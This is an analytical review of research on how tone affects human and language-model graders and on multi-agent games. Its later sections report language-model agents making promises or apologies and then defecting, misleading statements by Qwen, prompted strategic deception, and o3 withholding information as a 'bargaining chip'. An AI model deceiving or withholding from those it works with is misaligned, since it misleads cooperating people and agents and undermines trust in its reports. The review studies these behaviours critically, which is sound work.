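The crowdworkers' error reports put the three tones in the wrong order, the reverse of the researchers'. They reported the most errors in the cautious responses and the fewest in the assertive ones. For responses that misrepresented the request, the gap between crowdworkers and researchers also widened as the tone became more assertive.

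Complex language didn't have the same effect. Crowdworkers reported factual errors in 5.1% of the simple responses and 4.4% of the complex ones. But they did overlook repetition in complex and assertive text. They reported it in 1.2% of assertive responses, while the researchers reported it in 10.5%. Noticing repetition doesn't require looking anything up, so the effort of checking can't be the whole explanation.

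These results depend on the researchers' own marks, which they admit are not strictly unbiased. They knew the hypothesis and could see the tone of each response. Reading assertive responses more suspiciously, if they did so, would have widened the gap. The comparison also can't show whether independent experts would resist an assertive tone. Hosking and colleagues suggest that trained and incentivised annotators might do better, but they didn't test this.

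The samples are also small. Dividing 300 responses among five conditions gives about 60 each, and the researchers' percentages fit counts of 6 errors in 48 responses, 12 in 59 and 14 in 57. A rough calculation from these counts puts the gap for assertive responses 17 points above the gap for cautious ones, with a standard error of about 8. The gap for assertive responses is only 6 points larger than the gap for ordinary ones, and that difference could easily be chance.

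The hidden instructions changed the content too, so the responses are not matched pairs. When one model was told to be cautious and asked how to make sloe gin, it said it didn't know much about that and described ordinary gin instead. When told to be assertive, it gave a recipe. The cautious responses also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong.

Another problem is that the cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the main analysis excludes refusals. If models refused the questions they knew least about, the remaining cautious responses would answer easier questions and contain fewer errors for anyone to miss. Hosking and colleagues report that including refusals doesn't change their conclusions much. A smaller number of errors also can't easily explain the whole pattern, because crowdworkers marked errors at 57% of the researchers' rate in cautious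 responses but only 9% in assertive ones.

Assertiveness also correlated strongly with overall quality, at 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell whether assertive responses were better or better responses merely seemed more assertive. The second is quite likely, because the rating question was "How assertive and persuasive is the response?" under the heading "Persuasiveness", and a correct and complete answer should be more persuasive than a bad one, whatever its tone.

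The hidden instructions are somewhat better evidence about the direction of the effect because the researchers assigned them. Responses to the assertive instruction scored slightly higher for quality than ordinary responses, and responses to the cautious instruction scored lowest. But a response that avoids the question deserves a low score, so this comparison doesn't isolate tone.

### Experiments with hedged, warm and polite answers

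In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted omissions, contradictions or invented details in some explanations of a model's moral judgements, so they knew where the errors were without needing experts to find them. They then varied the confidence of the explanations by swapping words such as "might" for words such as "definitely". Each of 800 crowdworkers read one explanation and said whether it contained an error. The workers reported an error in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones.

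Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. However, the three percentages seem to include explanations without planted errors, since participants reported errors in about 58% of the flawed ones on average. Some of the drop might therefore come from fewer false alarms. Confident wording made people less likely to report an error, but these averages don't show how much worse they became at telling sound explanations from flawed ones.

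Tone had no significant effect on whether participants agreed with the model's judgement or trusted it, but this isn't strong evidence that tone doesn't affect trust. Participants who overlooked a planted error rated their trust 1.13 points higher, on a seven-point scale, than those who caught it. Even if missing the error caused all of that difference, a fall of ten percentage points in detection would raise average trust by only about 0.1 points, which could easily go undetected in the experiment. A grader's scores can therefore look unaffected by tone even when tone has made the grader less careful.

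Hedging can also help graders. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants read exchanges about placing puzzle pieces and judged whether the worker had placed a piece correctly. Perceived correctness was about 78 out of 100 with generic messages and 56 with hedged ones. The hedges also made people better at telling correct placements from wrong ones, because the researchers had used the right answers to decide where to put them. When the hedges depended on the model's own uncertainty, people didn't improve in the same way. Marking down hedged messages is reasonable if hedges go with mistakes, but participants did it in both cases.

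An explicit confidence label can sway ratings in a similar way. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated the accuracy of chatbot answers labelled high-confidence at 3.77 on average, and those labelled low-confidence at 3.62. The difference is small, but whether an answer was correct explained less than 1% of the variance in these ratings.

Warmth is easier to separate from content than confidence is. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 people answer six difficult multiple-choice questions with help from either a neutral or a warm chatbot. The warm chatbot's initial answers were the neutral ones rewritten with emojis, "Amazing question!" at the start and a friendly closing line. Each participant saw three correct answers and three wrong ones, and could check them online.

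Warmth roughly doubled the odds that participants would agree with a wrong answer (*p* = 0.030). Its estimated effect on agreement with correct answers was similar but narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). The simplest reading is that people agree somewhat more with a warm chatbot whether or not it is right. Warmth had no significant effect on accuracy or on whether people checked other sources. Because Yazan and colleagues ran many tests, the one significant effect needs replication. The difference in tone was also modest, since participants already found the neutral chatbot fairly warm.

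Agreeing with a user is a matter of substance, although people often confuse it with a friendly tone. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, varied the two separately in an experiment with 804 people. Participants read about a personal dispute and then an AI answer, written in a human-like or machine-like style, that either took the user's side or said the user was in the wrong. They rated the answers that took the user's side about 9% higher in quality.

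The effects of siding with the user held across both styles. The Decoder, a technology news site, likewise reports that a neutral, machine-like tone made no difference in the version of the research published in *Science*. This means that a cold style didn't cancel the effect of agreement, but style could still have changed the quality ratings by itself.

Politeness can also make a message more effective. In *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), 158 people took on scripted intentions, such as eating an unhealthy meal, and chatted with a bot that recommended something else. The direct bot said "You should not" and then "You should". The polite bot asked whether they had considered an alternative. The polite bot provoked less anger, and people said they were more likely to follow its advice, although they also found it boring.

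Courtesy may not explain the whole effect. Some of the polite messages gave a reason, such as a smaller carbon footprint, that the direct examples lacked. The two styles also made different requests, because "you should" is an instruction and "have you considered" leaves the choice open.

People don't always prefer politeness. Cox and colleagues review earlier research, including an experiment with an exercise robot in which people found the polite version friendly but sometimes disingenuous, while the impolite version made them exercise harder. In another experiment, people generally thought a robot refusing an inappropriate request should be direct and formal. A grader who always rewards politeness would misjudge both cases if the aims were a hard workout and a clear refusal.

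### When courtesy is what users want

One defence of graders who reward courtesy or confidence is that the system's users may like the same things, and pleasing those users may be the only goal.

This is a good answer when the question is how much people like a response. Hosking and colleagues told the graders who scored overall quality to use whatever criteria they thought important and to consider how happy they would be to receive the response. A grader who enjoys an assertive manner and scores it highly has followed those instructions. The same is true of voters on public leaderboards that ask only which answer they prefer. If the question is whether people will follow the advice, courtesy may matter for the reason Cox and colleagues found.

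It doesn't answer "Is the response factually incorrect?", because people's preferences don't affect whether a statement is true. It also fails if "cooperative" refers to payoffs, since thanking the buyer doesn't change the price.

Liking a response does not show that it is good for the person who receives it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the answers that people rated higher made them 28% less willing to repair the relationship. Stanford University (2026) reports that participants found the agreeable and less agreeable AI equally objective, so they had no obvious reason to discount the agreeable one's advice.

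The defence also assumes that graders know what they are rewarding. A grader who knowingly adds a point for courtesy is expressing a preference, but one who comes to believe that the courteous message is more accurate has misjudged the substance. Similarly, Nisbett and Wilson's students came to find the cold instructor's accent irritating.

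## How tone sways language models used as judges

Tone changes language models' verdicts as well as people's, and a friendlier tone sometimes makes the models' verdicts worse. Unlike a crowdworker, a language model can check every claim in a long answer without getting bored or losing money. But it learned from text that people wrote, and often from their ratings as well.

### Emotional answers to maths and science questions

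Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, built a set of tests called CALM (Comprehensive Assessment of Language Model Judge Biases). To test emotional tone, they took 500 maths and science questions and had GPT-4-Turbo write a better and a worse answer to each. They told it to make the worse answer correct, complete and about as long as the better one, but less clear, coherent and satisfying.

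GPT-4-Turbo then rewrote one of the two answers in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, with instructions to keep the content, the conclusion and the length. Six judges compared the two answers before and after the rewrite. Each judge had to pick a winner, so a changed verdict means the judge switched to the other answer. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed.

| Judge | Better answer made cheerful | Better answer made sad | Better answer made angry | Better answer made fearful | Worse answer made emotional (average) |
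|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20% | 34% | 36% | 36% | 8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 32% | 73% | 63% | 75% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 66% | 76% | 65% | 2% |
| GLM-4 | 23% | 69% | 62% | 73% | 7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 3% |
| Qwen2-72B | 27% | 69% | 72% | 76% | 9% |

Random variation can't explain these figures, because the judges changed at most 3% of their verdicts when they saw the same unmodified pair twice. Cheerful rewrites did the least damage, but they still made the better answer lose many comparisons it would otherwise have won. GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weakest of the six models, was the hardest to sway, so a more capable judge isn't necessarily more robust.

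Emotion in the worse answer had little effect, as we'd expect if judges dislike emotional answers. Most judges already preferred the better answer, and disliking the emotion would only strengthen that preference.

The headline figures hide this difference because they average all eight conditions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figure of 34% is far too low for a sad, angry or fearful better answer and far too high for an emotional worse one. The averages also make emotion look much more harmful than length, since padding out an answer changed only 5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's verdicts. But Ye and colleagues padded only the worse answers, so the fair comparison is with the 3% for emotional worse answers.

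In one example, two explanations addressed whether "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "lever" and "litter". Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as the judge, preferred the formal explanation to the jokey one. GPT-4-Turbo then rewrote the formal explanation in an angry tone, ending it with "Get it right!" The judge still called it "more direct and technically precise" but chose the jokey one, because the confrontational tone "might be off-putting to some users". Both versions of the formal explanation wrongly place "laughter" after "litter" in the alphabet, when it comes before "lever", yet the judge called the explanation accurate both times.

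It's debatable whether the judge was wrong to take the anger into account. Helpfulness was one of its criteria, and a pupil may learn less from somebody who shouts. Ye and colleagues count every such change as bias, which assumes that tone doesn't affect helpfulness.

The rewrites may also have made the answers less clear. An answer that gains expressions of grief but stays the same length probably loses some of its explanation. Five evaluators confirmed that nearly all the rewrites showed the intended emotion and that at least 93% introduced no other bias, but their guidelines didn't include comparing clarity. A neutral paraphrase of the same length would have been a useful baseline.

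The emotions were also much stronger than those in ordinary business messages. In Ye and colleagues' example of a frustrated tone, a comparison of two decimals "ruthlessly reveals the cruelty of reality". A judge that penalizes this language may not penalize "thank you for your patience".

### Making the worse answer more appealing

Zhou and colleagues developed their definition of bias for JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that tests whether an appealing style can lead a judge to prefer the worse of two responses. It covers 12 features, including length, formatting, emotional tone, assertiveness and the position of a response. The researchers sampled 500 pairs per feature from a dataset in which people had already chosen the better of two responses. For tone, they used only pairs in which the worse response was at most twice as long as the better one.

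Gemini 2.0 Flash then rewrote both responses, removing the feature from the better one and adding it to the worse one. This produced crossed pairs, like the blunt offer of 80 against the courteous offer of 95. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro judged every rewritten pair, and the researchers discarded any pair where its choice differed from the original human one. This left 397 pairs for emotional tone and 351 for assertiveness.

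Zhou and colleagues tested 11 generative judges and seven reward models. They took only the pairs that a judge got right before the rewrite and counted how many it got wrong afterward.

| Type of judge | Verdicts reversed by assertiveness | Verdicts reversed by emotional tone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Kimi K2 | 6–12% | 3–8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | 18–35% | 11–22% |
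| Four language models fine-tuned as judges | 26–68% | 21–51% |
| Seven reward models | 6–28% | 5–15% |

Assertiveness reversed a larger share of verdicts than emotional tone did for all 18 judges. It had the largest effect on Prometheus-7B-V2.0, a model trained specifically to evaluate other models, reversing 68% of its correct verdicts. Formatting, however, distorted verdicts more than emotional tone did for every judge, and more than assertiveness did for every judge except Prometheus.

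The researchers conclude that reasoning before the verdict makes judges less susceptible to bias. Their results for tone don't support this very well. Kimi K2, which they don't count as a reasoning model, had fewer reversals than DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini for both assertiveness and emotional tone.

These percentages may be too high for the stronger judges, because Zhou and colleagues don't report how often a judge changed its verdict on an unmodified pair. Flips from wrong to right give a rough idea of how often verdicts change by chance. Over all 12 features, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong on 384 of the 4,504 pairs and from wrong to right on 291, a net loss of 93 verdicts, or 2%. GPT-3.5-Turbo went from right to wrong on 1,087 pairs and from wrong to right on only 118, a net loss of 22%. Rewriting seems to have changed Claude's verdicts in both directions, whereas it mostly shifted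 GPT-3.5-Turbo's towards the worse response.

The filter may instead have made the percentages too low. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choice could differ from the human one because the rewrite had changed the substance, because the two choices already differed before the rewrite, or because the new tone had swayed the model. Discarding pairs where the tone swayed the model removes the cases in which tone is most persuasive. The filter discarded 30% of the assertiveness pairs and 21% of the emotional ones, and nobody knows how many of these disagreements had each cause.

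Two PhD students checked a small sample of the remaining pairs and judged that the better response was still better in all 12 emotional pairs and 15 of the 16 assertive ones. This is reassuring about the pairs that passed the filter, but the students didn't check the ones it removed.

Emotional tone reversed 74% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's verdicts in some of CALM's conditions, but only 5.5% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in JudgeBiasBench. The main reason for the difference is probably that CALM's large effects come from adding emotion to the better answer, while JudgeBiasBench adds it to the worse one. In the closest CALM condition, where the worse answer is cheerful, between 2% and 13% of verdicts changed, which is about the same range as for the stronger judges in JudgeBiasBench. Judges seem to penalize an emotional answer far more than they favor a cheerful one.

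### Hedged answers in four language varieties

Hedging is more plausibly part of a message's substance than cheerfulness is. Developers also often want it, because a model's wording should reflect its uncertainty. If judges give hedged messages lower scores, they reward models for unwarranted confidence.

*Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026) tests this in several languages. It starts from EMBER, a benchmark that Lee and colleagues published in 2025. According to Datta and Baitalik, EMBER showed that judges penalise expressions of uncertainty even in correct answers, both when they score one answer and when they compare two.

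Their own benchmark, PolyJudge-Uncertain, starts with 320 short factual questions, each with a correct and an incorrect answer. The researchers wrote every answer in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), once plainly and once with a phrase such as "I think" or "probably" in front, which makes 5,120 items. GPT-4o-mini was the only judge, and it always saw the correct reference answer.

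A pilot with five questions seemed to confirm the earlier finding. The judge accepted 95% of correct plain answers but only 60% of correct hedged ones. When Datta and Baitalik read the errors, they found that some of their sentence templates were unnatural or ambiguous, especially in Hindi, and that the judge could have misread them. They rewrote the templates, added automatic quality checks and ran the full benchmark, in which the judge accepted 99.84% of correct plain answers and 99.92% of correct hedged ones.

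The bad templates are a plausible explanation, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because the full benchmark also has many more questions. The pilot's five questions in four language varieties give only 20 correct hedged answers, of which the judge must have rejected eight. At most five of those eight were in Hindi, so the Hindi templates can't explain all the rejections. Judging the original five questions again with the new templates would have shown whether the templates were the cause.

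The ten remaining errors were unrelated to hedging. Seven came from one question for which the benchmark listed "Luna" as a wrong answer for the Moon.

Datta and Baitalik then showed the judge two answers to the same question, in random order, and asked which was more correct. The judge could also declare a tie.

| Pair | Plain answer wins | Hedged answer wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
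| Both incorrect | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Plain answer incorrect, hedged answer correct | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

GPT-4o-mini uses tone as a tie-break. When both answers were correct, it chose the plain one in 99.7% of cases, and all four ties were in Hindi. It almost never chose the plain answer when that answer was wrong.

The judge's preference for plain answers did not reward good calibration. Someone who says "Paris" commits to more than someone who says "probably Paris", and so deserves more credit when both are right. The squared-error score used for the two financial advisers gives that credit. If "probably" means 70%, a correct plain answer has an error of 0 and a correct hedged one has an error of 0.09. But when both are wrong, the hedged answer should win, with an error of 0.49 compared with 1. The judge usually called those pairs a tie, and when it did pick a winner, it chose the plain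 answer almost four times as often as the hedged one.

Datta and Baitalik suggest a more mundane explanation, that judges favour answers that look like the reference when the questions are short and factual. A plain answer resembles the reference more closely than one that begins with "I think". They don't claim that judges always dislike hedging, and their results give no reason to expect the same preference in areas such as medical advice.

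### Why side-by-side comparison magnifies small differences

The same judge treated plain and hedged answers alike when judging them one at a time, but chose the plain one almost every time when comparing them side by side. A single small preference for plain answers can produce both results.

Suppose a judge privately gives a correct plain answer 9.0 points and a correct hedged one 8.9, and calls anything above 5 correct. Asked about each answer separately, it accepts both, and the penalty of 0.1 is invisible. Asked to pick the better one, it picks the plain answer. If its private scores also vary randomly, with standard deviation σ, and the average gap is δ, then

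P(plain answer wins) = Φ(δ / (√2 σ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a gap of 0.1 points and a standard deviation of 0.5, the plain answer wins 56% of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.1 it wins 76% of the time, and with 0.02 it wins practically always. The gap is the same in all three cases. A win rate near 100% therefore shows that a preference is large compared with the judge's own inconsistency, which may be very small.

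This also explains how there could be 1,276 wins out of 1,280 but only two reversals. In the crossed pairs, the judge had to weigh the hedge against the difference between a right and a wrong answer, and it could see the right answer.

Datta and Baitalik cite a 2025 paper by Jeong and colleagues, who argue that comparing answers can also strengthen a bias, because it draws the judge's attention to obvious superficial differences. If they are right, seeing the answers together would increase a penalty of 0.1 as well as reveal it, because the hedge is the only difference to notice when two answers state the same fact.

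PolyJudge-Uncertain can't show which explanation is right, because judges in its pointwise test decided only whether an answer was correct. Asking them for finely graded scores could settle the question. Comparison merely reveals an existing preference if the hedged answer consistently scores slightly lower on its own. It creates the preference if the two answers get identical scores separately and the plain one still wins every comparison.

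Ye and colleagues chose pairwise grading for most of CALM because they distrusted pointwise scores. They argue that objective scoring is hard without a reference answer and that contextual factors can easily influence the judge. Both concerns are reasonable, but comparing two answers helps much less when they differ only in wording.

### Judges that score altered answers lower

Some evidence suggests that modern judges handle these features well. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, tested pointwise scoring with six judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had GPT-4o rewrite 50 good answers in 11 ways each, for example by adding emotion, unnecessary length, an irrelevant reference or a factual error. Almost all kinds of altered answer scored lower on average than the originals, and the researchers describe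 the best judges as robust.

The size of the drop varied widely. GPT-4o gave the clean answers an average of 9.12 out of 10, the wordy versions 8.78 and those with an irrelevant or incorrect reference 3.94. Factual errors lowered the average from 9.20 to 3.38 with GPT-5.1 as judge and from 8.96 to 3.22 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A judge should mark down factual errors, so these drops aren't evidence about tone.

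Gao and colleagues give no separate figure for emotional tone in their discussion. They group it with length and elaborate detail as an "implicit" feature, and say that judges were less sensitive to such features than to explicit ones such as a false reference. This probably means that emotion lowered the scores slightly.

A judge that takes half a point off for enthusiasm is biased against enthusiasm, so the lower score isn't evidence of robustness. In this respect, Gao and colleagues' results agree with CALM, where judges also marked emotional answers down.

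The design makes any other result hard to detect. The 50 clean answers were the ones GPT-4o had scored highest out of 142, so they started near the top of the scale. An answer scored 9.12 could lose more than eight points but gain only 0.88, even if courtesy were worth a full point. Some of the 50 were also probably selected because of a lucky score, and would have scored lower the next time even without any changes. This selection effect matters mostly for GPT-4o, since scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 weren't used to choose the answers.

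Gao and colleagues also had GPT-4o score every altered answer and kept only those that received at least 9 points. GPT-4o rewrote the others and scored them again. This was meant to keep the quality high, but it selected versions that GPT-4o scored highly and so hid any penalty that GPT-4o would have given.

It also doesn't fit the results. If every altered answer had scored at least 9, GPT-4o's average for those with factual errors could hardly be 4.00. A stricter prompt in the main experiment might explain some of the difference, but when Gao and colleagues compared a minimal prompt with a detailed one, the detailed one lowered GPT-4o's average scores by less than one point. Until somebody explains the other four points, I'd put little weight on the exact figures.

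### When to expect a large effect

The gap in substance between two messages is the most useful thing to know when predicting whether tone will sway a judge. In PolyJudge-Uncertain, where judges compared a right answer with a wrong one and had a reference answer to check them against, assertiveness reversed the verdict in two of 1,280 pairs. In JudgeBiasBench, where one response was merely better than the other and judges had no reference answer, it reversed between 6% and 68% of correct verdicts. The judges and rewriting methods also differed, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the reference answer. Rerunning PolyJudge-Uncertain without the reference would be an easy way to test how much the reference matters.

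Ye and colleagues likewise suggest that bias has more influence when the answers are close in quality, because they found larger effects on everyday preference pairs than on maths and science questions. The idea is sensible, but the comparison is weak because they tested different biases on the two sets. Emotional tone also had very large effects on the maths and science questions.

This is a problem for judging offers in a negotiation, because prices differ by degrees and a judge often has no reference for which price is fair. A pairwise judge comparing a curt offer of 80 with a courteous offer of 81 is in much the same position as GPT-4o-mini comparing two correct answers.

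Some judges are also swayed by tone much more than others, and a judge's ordinary accuracy is a poor predictor of how much. Two reward models in JudgeBiasBench, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, both agreed with people on about 83% of the original pairs, but assertiveness reversed 6% of the Skywork model's correct verdicts and 21% of the other's. Anyone who relies on a judge should therefore test that judge, ideally on messages like the ones it will grade.

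None of these four studies tested a judge released in 2026, so their percentages may not apply to the newest models. They also didn't vary politeness or rudeness separately from other qualities. CALM's angry answers come closest, but anger is a poor substitute for bluntness because an angry answer scolds the reader ("Get it right!"), while a blunt one only leaves out the thanks ("80. That is an even split.").

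## Polite messages and uncooperative actions in multi-agent games

Anyone who tests a grader with rewritten messages has to decide whether each rewrite kept the substance, and careful readers often disagree about that. Games avoid much of this problem because the software records each player's messages separately from their actions, and the payoffs determine which actions help the other players. If an agent writes "let's work together" and then takes everything, the action alone shows that the agent behaved uncooperatively.

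### Games in which talk is cheap

In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with penalty points. Each player takes 2 points if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector takes 0 and the other player takes 10. Defecting always lowers a player's own penalty, from 2 to 0 if the other cooperates and from 10 to 6 if the other defects. But both players do worse when both defect than when both cooperate.

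A *public-goods game* creates the same conflict in a group. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), language models play a version in which five agents each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so each contributed token returns only 0.32 to the agent who gave it. Everyone ends with 32 tokens if all contribute everything, and with 20 if nobody contributes. An agent who keeps everything while the other four give everything ends with 45.6.

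Players can often send messages before they choose. Economists call these messages *cheap talk* if sending them carries no penalty and doesn't bind the sender. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a rational opponent should ignore them. Whatever a player plans to do, they want the other to cooperate, because that lowers their own penalty from 6 to 0 if they defect and from 10 to 2 if they cooperate. Either way, they have a reason to write "let's cooperate", so the message doesn't reveal their plan. In a repeated game, a player who breaks a promise may lose the other's trust, which gives players some reason to keep their promises.

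Language models don't follow this theory closely. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) gave agents a cooperative or selfish personality and let them exchange a message before each choice. Exchanging messages made Llama 4 Maverick more cooperative in Arabic and in most of the English games, but less cooperative in Vietnamese. It made GPT-4o slightly less cooperative in all three languages. "Trust" was among the most common distinctive words in the English messages, although half of the agents were told to be selfish.

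In another game, both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. Non-binding messages should help there, since neither player gains by misleading the other. Yet in repeated games, both models coordinated less well with messages than without them. The results varied a lot between runs, so I wouldn't conclude that messages harm coordination in general. But they suggest that we can't infer what an agent will do from how friendly its messages are or from what a rational player would do.

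### Apologies followed by defection

Ufeoshi and colleagues tested whether language models that apologise go on to cooperate. They told two copies of the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had supposedly ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words if it did, and chose a reason from a list that included remorse, politeness and repairing trust. The researchers then showed each copy what the other had written and asked for its next move in a separate prompt.

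They ran 8,160 of these trials, varying the penalties and the supposed outcome. In 94% of them, the models also received an invented history of one earlier round. The table shows the share of trials in which the first agent cooperated on its next move.

| Model | After defecting alone, with an apology | After defecting alone, without one | After both defected, with an apology | After both defected, without one |
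|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 41% | 79% | 51% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | Almost always apologised | 100% | Almost always apologised |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | Almost always apologised | 99% | Almost always apologised |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | Not stated | 49% | 94% |

An apology from Claude after it had defected was a fairly good sign of cooperation. After both players had defected, Mistral cooperated 45 percentage points less often when it apologised than when it didn't. A grader who gave every apology an extra point would tend to favour the more cooperative Claude agents but the less cooperative Mistral agents.

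The agents chose whether to apologise, so these differences don't show that apologising changed what they did. A grader who only wants to predict the next move doesn't need to know whether apologising had an effect, but does need to know which model wrote the apology and what happened before it. For example, when Claude had cooperated and its opponent had defected, Claude then cooperated less often if it apologised (48%) than if it didn't (68%).

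Mistral apologised almost every time it was the victim. In all 30 trials of this kind without an invented history, both agents apologised and then both defected.

The agents' stated reasons were no more reliable. When an agent had defected alone and said it wanted to repair trust, about 74% of Claude's trials ended in mutual cooperation, compared with 23% of Mistral's. About half of those Mistral trials ended in mutual defection.

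Ufeoshi and colleagues also quote a few exchanges in which an agent's message didn't match its next move. In one, a Mistral agent expressed regret and proposed cooperating in the next round, but then both agents defected. In another, a Claude agent proposed that both choose "OptionB", the cooperative move, and then defected against an opponent who cooperated. In a third, a Claude agent suggested that they "cooperate with OptionA", the name for defection, and both agents chose it. The researchers selected these exchanges as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how often such mismatches occur.

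In a second experiment, an agent could back up its apology by taking on some of its opponent's penalty points. This seemed to work for GPT-5.5. After defecting while its opponent cooperated, it offered compensation in 29 of 30 trials, and both agents then cooperated in all 29. Mistral offered compensation in all 30 trials, but only one ended in mutual cooperation. The Mistral agent that offered compensation then cooperated in 18 of the 30, so much of the failure came from its opponent defecting.

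Claude's trials ended in mutual cooperation less often with compensation (3 of 14) than without it (9 of 16), though with so few trials the difference could be chance. Compensating the other player is better evidence of cooperative behaviour than apologising, because compensation itself benefits that player, but it doesn't guarantee that the next move will be cooperative.

### Grok's silence and Qwen's promises

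Seyedin and colleagues tested six models in the public-goods game, usually in groups of five copies of the same model. They describe Grok 3 as a model that defects honestly and Qwen Plus as a liar. Grok cooperated in 16% of its turns and broke 0.9% of its promises. Qwen made 143 explicit promises, such as "I will contribute 15 tokens", and broke about 19 of them (13.3%).

These figures come from different conditions. The 16% comes from groups that couldn't exchange messages and had no manager to punish anyone. Those agents couldn't make promises, so the 0.9% must come from other experiments. Qwen's 13.3% combines results from all the experiments, including some with managers or other models in the group. The next table compares the two models under the same conditions. "Cooperation" here means contributing any amount.

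| Groups of one model | Grok cooperated | Qwen cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| No messages, no manager | 16% | 0% |
| No messages, no manager (another run) | 4.5% | 0% |
| Public messages, no manager | 95% | 55.5% |
| Public and private messages, no manager | 95% | 62% |
| Public and private messages, with a manager | 100% | 56–76% |

Grok seldom cooperated when it couldn't send messages, but nearly always did when it could. It broke few promises partly because it usually contributed when it was able to make them. "Defects honestly" therefore combines Grok's defection in games without messages with its honesty in games with them.

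Qwen fits its description better. In groups with public messages and no manager, 33.5% of its messages that stated an intention didn't match its contribution. With a manager who could punish agents, Qwen contributed more often but still made misleading statements at rates between 13% and 33%. Still, a model that breaks 13.3% of its explicit promises keeps most of them, so a grader who ignored all of Qwen's promises would lose useful information.

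The estimates are also rough. If we treat the 143 promises as independent, the 95% interval for the share broken runs from about 9% to 20%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the same agents made several promises in each game. Results could also vary widely between runs of the same experiment. In silent groups without a manager, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 96% of the time in one run and 55.5% in another.

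Private messages raised cooperation less than public ones. Across the six models, average cooperation was 59% without messages, 92% with public messages and 70% with only private messages. Some experiments also had elections for manager, in which agents privately offered rewards for votes. A friendly offer of a specific reward was usually unreliable. Of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace to the end, both sides kept only 18%, while voters broke 39% and managers broke 33%.

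### Overused resources and withheld information

An agent can be uncooperative without breaking a promise. It can take too much from a shared resource while sounding reasonable, or it can fail to help.

Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) study the first case in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, using a simulation in which four agents discuss how to share a resource, such as fish in a lake, and then each decide how much to take. They prompted one of the four to behave badly in one of six ways. With GPT-4.1-mini as the model, four cooperative agents kept the resource going for all 12 rounds and never overused it. When one agent was uncooperative, the resource lasted 5.2 rounds on average, and 34% of the harvests were too large to sustain.

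The paper's definition of greed includes hiding it behind "polite or cooperative language". But the greedy agent's published prompt tells it to be openly selfish, and a sample message reads "I don't care about tomorrow. Today is what matters." The results for greed therefore don't show what happens when a greedy agent is polite.

The closest test is *strategic deception*, in which the agent makes cooperative statements while planning to defect. The resource lasted longer under deception than under open greed, perhaps because a deceiver has to restrain itself to stay believable and so does less damage. But the two kinds of agent also planned to take different amounts, so we can't tell how much their language mattered. A clean test would fix the harvests in advance and vary only the messages.

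The experiment also doesn't measure how often models behave this way without being told to. It shows how much harm a single uncooperative agent can do if the others don't stop it, which is a reason to check harvests as well as messages.

The second case is harder to notice, because an agent that ignores a request may leave no message to grade. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a game in which ten copies of a model each hold pieces of information that the others need for their tasks. Sending a piece is free, and the sender keeps a copy. The prompt tells every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains nothing by being selfish.

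OpenAI's o3 completed only 17% as many tasks as a simple program that always asked for what it needed and sent what others asked for. The smaller o3-mini managed 50%. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When the software answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the program's total, so it could evidently ask for information and finish its tasks. When the software made the requests and o3 had to answer them, o3 reached only 15%.

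They conclude that o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini withhold information. The evidence is strongest for o3. Their search found language about withholding information, bargaining or putting itself first in 39% of o3's private notes, and in one note o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Paying agents a small bonus for each piece they shared also nearly tripled the number of tasks o3 completed.

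For o3-mini, I doubt unwillingness explains much. Such language appeared in only 0.1% of its notes, and it answered 95% of requests in the ordinary game. When the software took over the requests, o3-mini's output fell from 50% to 17% of the program's total. Taking work away from an agent shouldn't make it do worse unless something else changes. The automatic requests may have been more than it could handle, since the software requested every missing piece in every round. Yadav and colleagues allow for this when they write that agents "choose not to (or fail to)" send information.

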